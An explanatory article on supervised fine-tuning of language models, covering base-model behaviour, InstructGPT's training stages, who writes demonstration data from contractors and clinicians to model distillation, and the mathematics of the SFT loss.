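# Supervised fine-tuning on expert-written demonstrations before reinforcement learning

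## What a pretrained model does with a request

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training AI assistants. It follows pretraining, in which a developer trains a large language model to predict text. It usually precedes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. During SFT, the developer trains the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses for it to imitate. Originally, people wrote those responses by hand.

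The best-known early model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) still call this sequence "now-standard", although they go on to question it. The argument for including SFT starts from how a pretrained model behaves without it.

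### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the model processes passages from web pages, books and code. At each position, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and the training set can be very large. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

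A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Software generates text with it by picking a token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

This kind of prediction requires a good deal of ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing that page correctly requires the algorithm for long multiplication. So a base model can often do what a user wants, but its training objective doesn't distinguish a good answer from any other likely continuation. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer, the next question in a quiz, or a complaint that somebody asked the same thing last week. A base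 model gives each of these a probability that roughly matches how often it follows that sort of text. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that better training data would not fix this, because good textbooks also include wrong answers in order to explain the mistakes. A base model that reads "Question", some options and then "Answer" could reasonably continue with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong. They offer this as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens, but they found such passages in a public pretraining dataset, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. More broadly, they argue that a base model's objective is to produce plausible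 text, and that any correct answers it gives are incidental to that objective.

### Two requests to GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues printed side by side outputs from the largest versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, each with 175 billion parameters. One prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests in French, about a child who ends up inside a tale of the gods, a young man who has an adventure in a distant era, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. None of them involved a frog. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which a lost and exhausted frog wants only to reach ancient Greece and jumps into a time machine.

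GPT-3's output is a sensible continuation of a list of writing prompts. A page that contains one writing prompt is quite likely to be such a list, perhaps from a teacher's website, and the other items would look much like these. The language is right and even the theme of time travel carries over, but the output shows no sign that the sentence was a request to the model.

The other prompt contains a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients and a question about the purpose of the list C in the code. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, A to D, in each of which C stores the value of a different one of its own entries. This is how the question would continue in a programming quiz. InstructGPT attempted an answer, writing that the list holds values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs and that the final result comes from it. Ouyang and colleagues note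 that this is not quite right. (The list holds one row of Pascal's triangle, which the function updates in place to get the next row.)

The researchers picked the prompts in these examples to illustrate the behaviour, though they did not pick among the outputs. GPT-3 does answer the code question about half of the time, as one would expect from a model that divides its probability between several kinds of document. The InstructGPT model in the comparison had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference SFT alone would produce.

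GPT-3 also received the bare request, with nothing in front of it. In 2022 few experienced users would have prompted it that way.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The older way to get an answer from a base model is to write a document whose most likely continuation is the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made this the main way of using the model. The user writes a prompt with several worked examples and then an unfinished one, which the model completes "simply by predicting what comes next". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reproduces the GPT-3 paper's standard illustration, which begins with "Translate English to French:", lists a few English words with their translations, and ends with "cheese =>". After several such pairs, the French word for cheese is almost the only plausible next entry.

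Brown and colleagues called this few-shot prompting, and used "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples and "one-shot" for an instruction with one. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. The examples do not change the model's weights, so they have no effect on later prompts that leave them out.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gain was modest because most of the knowledge was available without any examples. Examples also show what form the answer should take, which an instruction can leave unclear even to a person. Brown and colleagues mention the request "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves unclear what the table should include.

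The same trick can produce something close to a general assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 conversations between a person and a helpful AI before each request to Anthropic's base models. Two of the researchers had made up the conversations ad hoc. The base model then continued the request as a fifteenth conversation in the same style, and software cut off the output when the model began to write the person's next line. The larger models lost almost none of their ability on other tasks with this prompt, but small ones got worse, apparently because they handled the long prompt poorly.

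However, the model had to process these conversations for every request, and they ran to 4,600 words, more than half of the 8,192 tokens those models could take in. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have limits. A model that continues a transcript of an honest assistant may only imitate the sound of one, for example by implying that it can book a flight. To avoid processing the prompt each time, they experimented with fine-tuning the model to behave as if the prompt were there. This moves the effect of the examples out of the prompt and into the weights, which SFT does more directly.

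### Base models since GPT-3

GPT-3's behaviour is a poor guide to some newer base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several of them 500 competition mathematics questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. Given only the question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the researchers called a nearly pure base model, answered least often. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Meta's Llama model answered more often when a template presented the question as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant.

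The text around a question can greatly change a pretrained model's score, even when the weights stay the same. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% when it received only the question and 61.6% when it also received four worked examples. It solved none with the dialogue template, which had helped the other models.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would make these models "SFT-like" before any SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that pretraining used a lot of synthetic (machine-written) data, and warns that Qwen2.5 may not represent base models in general. Ettinger and colleagues state that they trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" after the main pretraining, and that they included instruction data and written-out reasoning to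 prepare the model for later stages.

So the boundary between pretraining and SFT has blurred, and a result on "base models" depends a good deal on which model the researchers used. Some base models still show the old behaviour, though. Bansal and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model to study its intermediate versions, and had to include eight worked examples in the test prompts because those versions "cannot reliably follow question-answering instructions".

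### The stages after pretraining

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote responses to a collection of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations. One full pass through such a dataset is an epoch.
2. **Reward model.** For each of a larger set of prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is.
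3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the fine-tuned model to score higher.

In the third stage, researchers usually call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. OpenAI also applied a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, in this case the model from the SFT stage. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

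SFT used far less compute than reinforcement learning or pretraining. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), and reinforcement learning took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, more than 700 times as much as SFT.

More recent procedures keep SFT in the same place but change what follows it. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues followed SFT with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which, at its simplest, a program checks whether the answer is right. Researchers often call a small SFT stage a cold start when its main purpose is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, although some papers use the phrase for reinforcement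 learning with no SFT before it.

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy actually produces. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If none of a model's attempts at a problem is correct, it has no reward to learn from. A related measure, entropy, is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same response each time, so further sampling adds little.

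### The same objective on different text

SFT trains the model as pretraining does, by raising the probability of each actual next token given the text before it. The loss function (the quantity that training reduces) is the same, except that normally only the tokens of the response count. The training text differs because each request in a demonstration is followed by what a helpful respondent would write, rather than by whatever somebody happened to write after it on the internet. After enough demonstrations, the most likely continuation of a request for a story about a frog is such a story, and a list of further writing prompts becomes improbable.

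Formatting helps to distinguish demonstrations from pretraining text. Developers wrap each demonstration in a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Chan and colleagues point out that these markers are not expected to occur in the pretraining text, so everything the model has seen after the assistant's marker is a successful response to an instruction. In their account, the fine-tuned model is still mechanically predicting the next token, but what counts as a plausible continuation now also depends on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. This is the intended effect, and experiments are needed to determine how far a particular set of demonstrations achieves it.

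Fine-tuning on demonstrations can change a model's behaviour quickly. The RLHF Book includes an exercise in which the reader fine-tunes a base model with one billion parameters on No Robots, a dataset of human-written demonstrations, and prints its responses to the same prompts every 50 training steps. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled versions of the turn markers. After a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and then stops. It learns to stop from the demonstrations too, since each one ends where the answer ends.

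Bansal and colleagues describe pretraining and SFT as both using a fixed body of text from outside the model, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs. Reinforcement learning can therefore make responses less likely when the model tends to give them and should not. A demonstration cannot do this directly, because it contains one good response and no bad one.

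## Who writes the demonstrations

A fine-tuned model imitates the people who wrote its demonstrations, including their habits and mistakes. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT, using Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a training-data supplier. Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI chose the contractors and what they wrote.

### OpenAI's contractors

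OpenAI screened a larger pool of candidates on four criteria.

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and responses that could cause strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its researchers.
2. **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several model responses to the same prompt by quality, and OpenAI again compared their answers with its researchers' own.
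3. **Writing.** Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. Researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
4. **Coverage.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic category.

The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing, though the final choice was subjective. The only writing criterion tested tact, and no criterion tested knowledge of a field such as medicine or law.

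The contractors then went through onboarding, received written instructions for each task, and could ask researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to work out what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and skip prompts where this was very unclear. While producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed this order for its final evaluations, so it judged the model by a different standard from the one the contractors had followed when writing demonstrations.

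Nineteen contractors, about half of the team, answered a voluntary survey. Ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's, two had finished only high school, and none had a doctorate. About three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. The respondents may not represent the whole team, but the results are consistent with the screening. They were educated generalists whom OpenAI had trained for the job, and their expertise was mainly in knowing what OpenAI wanted a response to look like.

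Even with this training, two contractors comparing the same pair of responses preferred the same one only about 73% of the time. A demonstration therefore records one contractor's idea of a good answer, and another contractor might well have written something different.

### What the contractors wrote

The training set for supervised fine-tuning had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of these, and 1,430 came from users of OpenAI's service. GPT-3's users mostly wrote text for it to continue and seldom sent it plain instructions, so OpenAI had no realistic instructions to start from and asked the contractors for three kinds of prompt: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on uses that customers had described when applying for access.

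OpenAI trained a first model on this material and began collecting real instructions from the customers who tried it. Customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts for the reward model and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations are therefore the part of InstructGPT's data least like what customers asked for.

There are also fewer different tasks than prompts. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a contractor writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and adds several tweets, each with the answer "Positive" or "Negative". With ten tweets, for example, software can make ten demonstrations of this same task. In each one, the model labels one tweet after seeing the other nine with their answers.

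This helps explain why the responses are so short. For prompts that contractors wrote, the median response was 18 tokens long, and a quarter were 9 tokens or fewer. Those prompts had a median length of 324 tokens, presumably because many contained worked examples. Responses to users' prompts were longer, with a median of 39 tokens and a mean of 88. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of examples gives about 620,000 tokens of responses, or roughly five novels' worth of text, for the whole collection, including the part OpenAI held back for validation.

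The contractors' demonstrations were still better training data than a much larger quantity of repurposed data. OpenAI also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of existing research datasets with instructions added. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors rated both models slightly below the one trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that research datasets favour tasks whose answers are easy to score. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favoured data written with OpenAI's customers in mind, so it does not show that the contractors' examples were better for every purpose.

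### Sixty-five answers from clinicians

Google's Med-PaLM is a well-documented case of specialists writing the demonstrations. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had already fine-tuned on a broad collection of instruction data. Flan-PaLM did well on multiple-choice medical exams, but clinicians found that only 61.9% of its long answers to questions from the public agreed with the scientific consensus.

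Five clinicians wrote model answers to questions drawn at random from three sets of consumer health queries. The clinicians worked in the United States and the United Kingdom and had experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and paediatrics. They discarded questions they felt unable to answer ideally, for instance because nobody knew the necessary facts, which left 65 examples.

Singhal and colleagues trained fewer numbers on these demonstrations than ordinary SFT would. They froze all of Flan-PaLM's weights and adjusted only a "soft prompt", a block of p × e numbers placed in front of every input, where p is the number of artificial tokens in the block and e is the number of values representing each token. They trained this block on the clinicians' answers with the usual next-token loss. An ordinary written prompt with instructions or worked examples followed the soft prompt.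 They chose this method because fine-tuning the full model would have needed more computing and more of the clinicians' time.

For the evaluation, Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and clinicians answered 140 questions that were not among the training examples. Nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, with one rater per answer. Five people without medical training judged how helpful the answers were.

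| Share of answers that raters judged to… | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| be potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| be helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

These are large gains from 65 examples, but incorrect or inappropriate content became slightly more common, by about four answers in 140. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but give it more chances to be wrong. Med-PaLM still made far more errors than the clinicians, whose answers were almost never wrong and also left out less.

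It is hard to tell how much the writers' medical expertise mattered, because the study had no comparison model trained on 65 careful answers by generalists. Some of the improvement may have come from thoroughness and tone, which a good non-specialist could also demonstrate. The clinicians' knowledge probably helped most in choosing what an answer had to include and in rejecting questions without a sound answer.

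### Employees and volunteers

OpenAI did not release its demonstrations, so outside researchers had to collect their own. *Free Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 prompts and responses in March and April 2023, with prizes for the most productive. The categories followed those in the InstructGPT paper. Databricks told the employees not to use generative AI, because it wanted a dataset that anyone could use commercially and OpenAI's terms restricted the use of its models' outputs to build competing models.

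OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Some wrote as the user, some wrote as the assistant, and others rated and ranked the results. Participation was open, but the contributors were not representative. Among those who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

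The Aya dataset addressed the scarcity of demonstrations in languages other than English. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 204,114 prompt-response pairs in 65 languages from 2,997 contributors in 119 countries. For many of these languages, the scarce expertise was fluency. Contributors wrote about two thirds of the pairs from scratch and made the rest by correcting and improving existing examples.

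The three projects show that a company or community can gather tens or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations without a large payroll, though with less control. OpenAI could screen its 40 contractors and answer their questions individually, which is hardly possible with 13,500 volunteers. Such projects depend more on rating and reviewing the demonstrations afterward.

### Llama 2 and the limits of human writing

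By 2023 Meta had reason to doubt that buying more demonstrations was the best use of its money. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, began with millions of examples from public datasets and found many of them lacking in diversity and quality. They got better results by setting these aside and using several thousand examples written to their own specifications by paid annotators. They stopped collecting at 27,540. (*LIMA*, another paper from 2023, used only 1,000.)

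Meta's researchers then examined 180 examples and found that samples from the model they had fine-tuned on annotators' responses were often as good as the annotators' own. Meta concluded that it should put more of its annotation effort into comparisons, in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one, and it eventually collected more than a million of these.

A model can match the people it learned from, according to Touvron and colleagues, because annotators vary a great deal. SFT teaches the model to imitate all of them, including the careless ones, and the best annotators' writing limits what it can learn this way. People agree more readily about which of two responses is better than about how to write one. They can also recognise a good poem or proof that they could not have written. If a developer samples several responses and a person picks the best, the result can be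 better than either the model's typical response or what the person would have written.

Meta's check was small and concerned general requests to a chatbot, and "often as good" allows for many cases in which the human response was better. The finding does not show that a model could have replaced Med-PaLM's clinicians, whose answers contained errors much less often than the model's. But it weakened the case for routinely buying ordinary demonstrations, since a model that already writes like the average annotator has little to gain from more of that annotator's work.

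### How models write demonstrations

A simple method, called rejection sampling or best-of-K, is to have a model write K responses to each prompt and then fine-tune on the best. A reward model scores the responses, or a program checks them if the task has a definite answer. Meta used this method in the later rounds of training Llama 2. It sampled only from the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller versions on the same selected responses.

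The method depends on the model getting the answer right occasionally. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, ten attempts give a 40% chance of a usable demonstration and thirty give 79%. If the model never solves the problem, further sampling does not help. If the scorer is a reward model that gives higher scores to long or confident answers, those answers will fill the dataset.

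Copying a stronger model, known as distillation, avoids the first of these limits. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 demonstrations generated with text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT. Generating the data cost less than $500. They adapted their method for creating tasks from *Self-Instruct*, in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 human-written tasks and prompted GPT-3 to generate thousands more.

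*Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical example, BianQue-2.0, whose developers expanded its instruction data partly with material distilled from ChatGPT. A model trained this way may be imitating answers that no clinician wrote. Distillation also passes on the stronger model's mistakes and mannerisms, and the student has no independent source to correct them. People still contribute indirectly, because the stronger model learned from their demonstrations and preferences.

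In self-distillation, a model learns from text it produced itself under more favourable conditions. In an early example, Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave as if a long prompt were present. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to existing demonstrations. They showed a model the task and the human response, asked it to rewrite the response in its own words, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten version.

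The rewritten demonstration stays close to the original in content, but uses wording to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability. Training therefore has less to change, and in the reported experiments the model lost less of its ability on other tasks than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model must already be able to follow the instruction to rewrite, so the approach suits later rounds of training better than the first fine-tuning of a base model.

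### The data in published recipes

Open models make it possible to estimate how much human writing remains. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of all 939,344 examples in the SFT mixture for the Allen Institute for AI's model of the same name. Three sources consist mainly of responses that people wrote or edited: 100,000 examples from Aya, 9,500 from No Robots and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Together these make up about 12% of the mixture, or less than 2% without Aya. Another 89,982 examples come from FLAN, where the answers mostly derive from research datasets that people had labelled. Models wrote most of the rest, including 100,000 GPT-4 responses to prompts from real users.

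Reports from 2025 describe similar or more extensive use of models.

- **Llama-Nemotron.** NVIDIA's post-training dataset had about 33 million examples, of which some 97% were mathematics and code. Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, in *Llama-Nemotron*, took prompts from public sources or generated them, and models wrote the responses.
- **Qwen3.** For difficult reasoning problems, Alibaba's Qwen team generated several candidate solutions with an earlier model, QwQ-32B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* mentions human annotators at the point where that model kept failing, and their task was to assess whether its responses were accurate. The smaller Qwen3 models learned largely from the bigger ones.
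- **Kimi K2.** Moonshot's Kimi Team, in *Kimi K2*, used its own earlier and specialised models to write candidate responses, which other models or people then judged. To teach the use of software tools, the team simulated users and thousands of tools, and kept the attempts that met the requirements of the task.
- **Olmo 3.** For the reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues reused prompts from earlier chat datasets, OpenAssistant among them, and had DeepSeek-R1 write new reasoning and answers.

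Olmo 3's training data keeps the volunteers' questions but replaces their answers with ones written by a model. One reason is that reasoning models need demonstrations with long written-out working, often thousands of tokens, which few people would write at a reasonable price. Even for DeepSeek-R1's small cold-start set, human annotators edited solutions that a model had written.

This evidence doesn't show exactly what share of the demonstrations people write for current models. Developers are more likely to name the models that generated responses than to report how many hours people spent checking them, and companies with closed models publish even less. Across the published recipes, people supply many of the prompts, set the standards and check difficult cases, while models write most of the text that the new model imitates.

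### What hired professionals produce now

Spending on human experts has nevertheless grown. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of it to contractors.

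Some of this work still includes demonstrations. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI, describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was helping train. The project paused after she had worked on it for two days, and Mercor then cancelled it. Her next job was to assess existing conversations between chatbots and users.

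The list of criteria, or rubric, is now an important product. Software can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work in their fields. Unlike a demonstration, which shows the model one response, a rubric can score any number of new ones. It can also steer reinforcement learning towards better answers than the expert would have written, if the criteria capture what matters.

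*HealthBench* is an example of such work in medicine. To test models from OpenAI and other developers, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 different criteria in total. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, for example for advising a patient to seek emergency care, and a language model checks whether a response meets it. For Med-PaLM, clinicians wrote training examples and a separate panel of clinicians judged the finished answers, whereas the HealthBench physicians wrote rubrics that can be reused to score new answers.

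Professionals also write test tasks. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, with an average of 14 years of experience. These experts supplied assignments based on their real work, along with the finished document, spreadsheet or design. Other professionals compared the experts' work with what models produced. The experts' work has the same form as a demonstration, but GDPval uses it to evaluate models, not to train them.

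Everyday contract work seems to lean towards grading. According to Fortune, Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to judge how well a model has drafted a legal brief or a financial memo. Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months. No public breakdown separates demonstrations from rubrics, grading and test tasks, so the industry's growth is poor evidence that companies are buying more demonstrations.

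Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. The advertisement Katya first saw offered $45 an hour or more for copywriting. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found in early December 2026 that the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged across platforms from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. AITraining.jobs runs a job board, so it has an interest in attracting applicants. An advertised hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours a person will get.

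Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor, which is what the civil rights attorneys earn in about twenty minutes.

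## The training step

The training software treats every demonstration as one sequence of tokens that contains both the prompt and the response, whether a contractor, a clinician or another model wrote it.

### From a demonstration to a loss

The chat template sets the layout of the sequence. The RLHF Book describes a layout, derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, in which every message starts with a special token and the name of a role and ends with an end-of-turn token. A system message can come before the user's and assistant's messages, with the developer's instructions, such as today's date or an order to talk like a pirate.

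When somebody uses the finished model, software lays out the conversation in the same format, adds the opening of an assistant message, and lets the model continue. Every response in the training data ends with the end-of-turn token, so the model learns to produce it and stop.

A mask leaves the prompt out of the loss by multiplying the loss on each token by 1 if it belongs to the response and by 0 if it belongs to the prompt. Masking matters most when responses are short, as in InstructGPT's data, where an unmasked loss would mostly have measured how well the model predicted prompts. For conversations with several turns, developers compute the loss on either the last assistant message or all of them. Using all of them gives more training text per conversation, but it also trains the model on any weak earlier replies.

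Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard loss for a prompt x and a response y:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token yₜ given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response, and Σₜ sums over the positions in the response. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the total is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole response.

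### Translating one word

Suppose the prompt is "Translate to French: cheese" and the response is "fromage", followed by the end-of-turn token. Suppose also that "fromage" is a single token. The numbers below are invented.

| Response token | Probability before SFT | Loss before | Probability after SFT | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fromage | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end of turn | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
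| whole response | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.855 | 0.16 |

Almost two thirds of the initial loss comes from the token that ends the response, because the base model predicts more text after "fromage", perhaps another word to translate or a sentence about cheese.

Some of the other 1.61 may also concern form. A model can know the French word and still give it a probability of only 0.2, because a page might continue with a line break, a quotation mark or "The French word is". Much of what the model learns from this demonstration is therefore the form of an answer: giving the word directly and then stopping. The balance would be different for a response of several hundred tokens, where the end-of-turn token is a tiny part of the total, or for a response containing facts the model did not know.

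### Changing the weights

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the log loss, each training step pushes up the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push is therefore largest for demonstrated tokens to which the model currently gives a low probability. In the cheese example, it starts at 0.8 for "fromage" and 0.95 for the end-of-turn token, and falls to 0.1 and 0.05 once the model has learned the response.

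Software then works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the scores, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for one batch of demonstrations at a time. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

Developers usually use a lower learning rate in SFT than in pretraining, because the datasets and batches are smaller and the model is already good. For OLMo 2, the RLHF Book gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

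O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared training settings across nine Qwen3 and Llama models, using four datasets from customers of Baseten, the AI infrastructure company where they work. When they trained all the weights, the best learning rate was around 3 × 10⁻⁵. They also tested LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones. Its best learning rate was about 10⁻³ at every model size, and it typically achieved 98% of the improvement in loss that full fine-tuning did. In the LoRA runs, the choice of dataset accounted for more than half of the variation in the final loss, while learning rate and batch size each accounted for at most 7%.

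### What the loss ignores

The loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gives to the token in the demonstration, not on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. Suppose that a demonstrator summarises an email as "The large order arrives on Tuesday". A model that gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.3 has a loss of 0.51 on that word. If it gives "Tuesday" 0.6 and "Thursday" 0.3, the loss is the same, although three summaries in ten would then name the wrong day.

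In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They noted that the supervised fine-tuning loss does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. This was one of their reasons for also training on human comparisons. A person comparing two whole summaries can mark one down for a made-up fact and ignore the choice of synonym.

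As with Llama 2, the model also learns to imitate the poor demonstrations, which Stiennon and colleagues counted as another fault of the loss. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows where this comes from. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising a quantity called the forward KL divergence:

KL = Σ q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

The sum runs over possible responses y. q(y | x) is how often demonstrators give response y to prompt x, and p(y | x) is the model's probability for it. The divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a response that demonstrators sometimes write. To keep it low, the model has to spread its probability over all the responses in the data, which Sun calls mass-covering behaviour.

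For example, suppose that 80% of annotators give a careful answer to a prompt and 20% give a careless one. A model that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.50, while one that gives the careful answer 99% of the time has an average loss of 0.93, even though it is the better assistant.

Developers can reduce this problem after training by always taking the model's most probable token instead of sampling. Stiennon and colleagues did so in their final evaluations because it gave better summaries. This method helps when good answers outnumber bad ones in the data, but not when most demonstrators make the same mistake.

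*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls SFT a "behaviorist" approach for a similar reason. SFT trains a model to imitate good summaries without defining what makes a summary good, so the only standard is resemblance to the examples.

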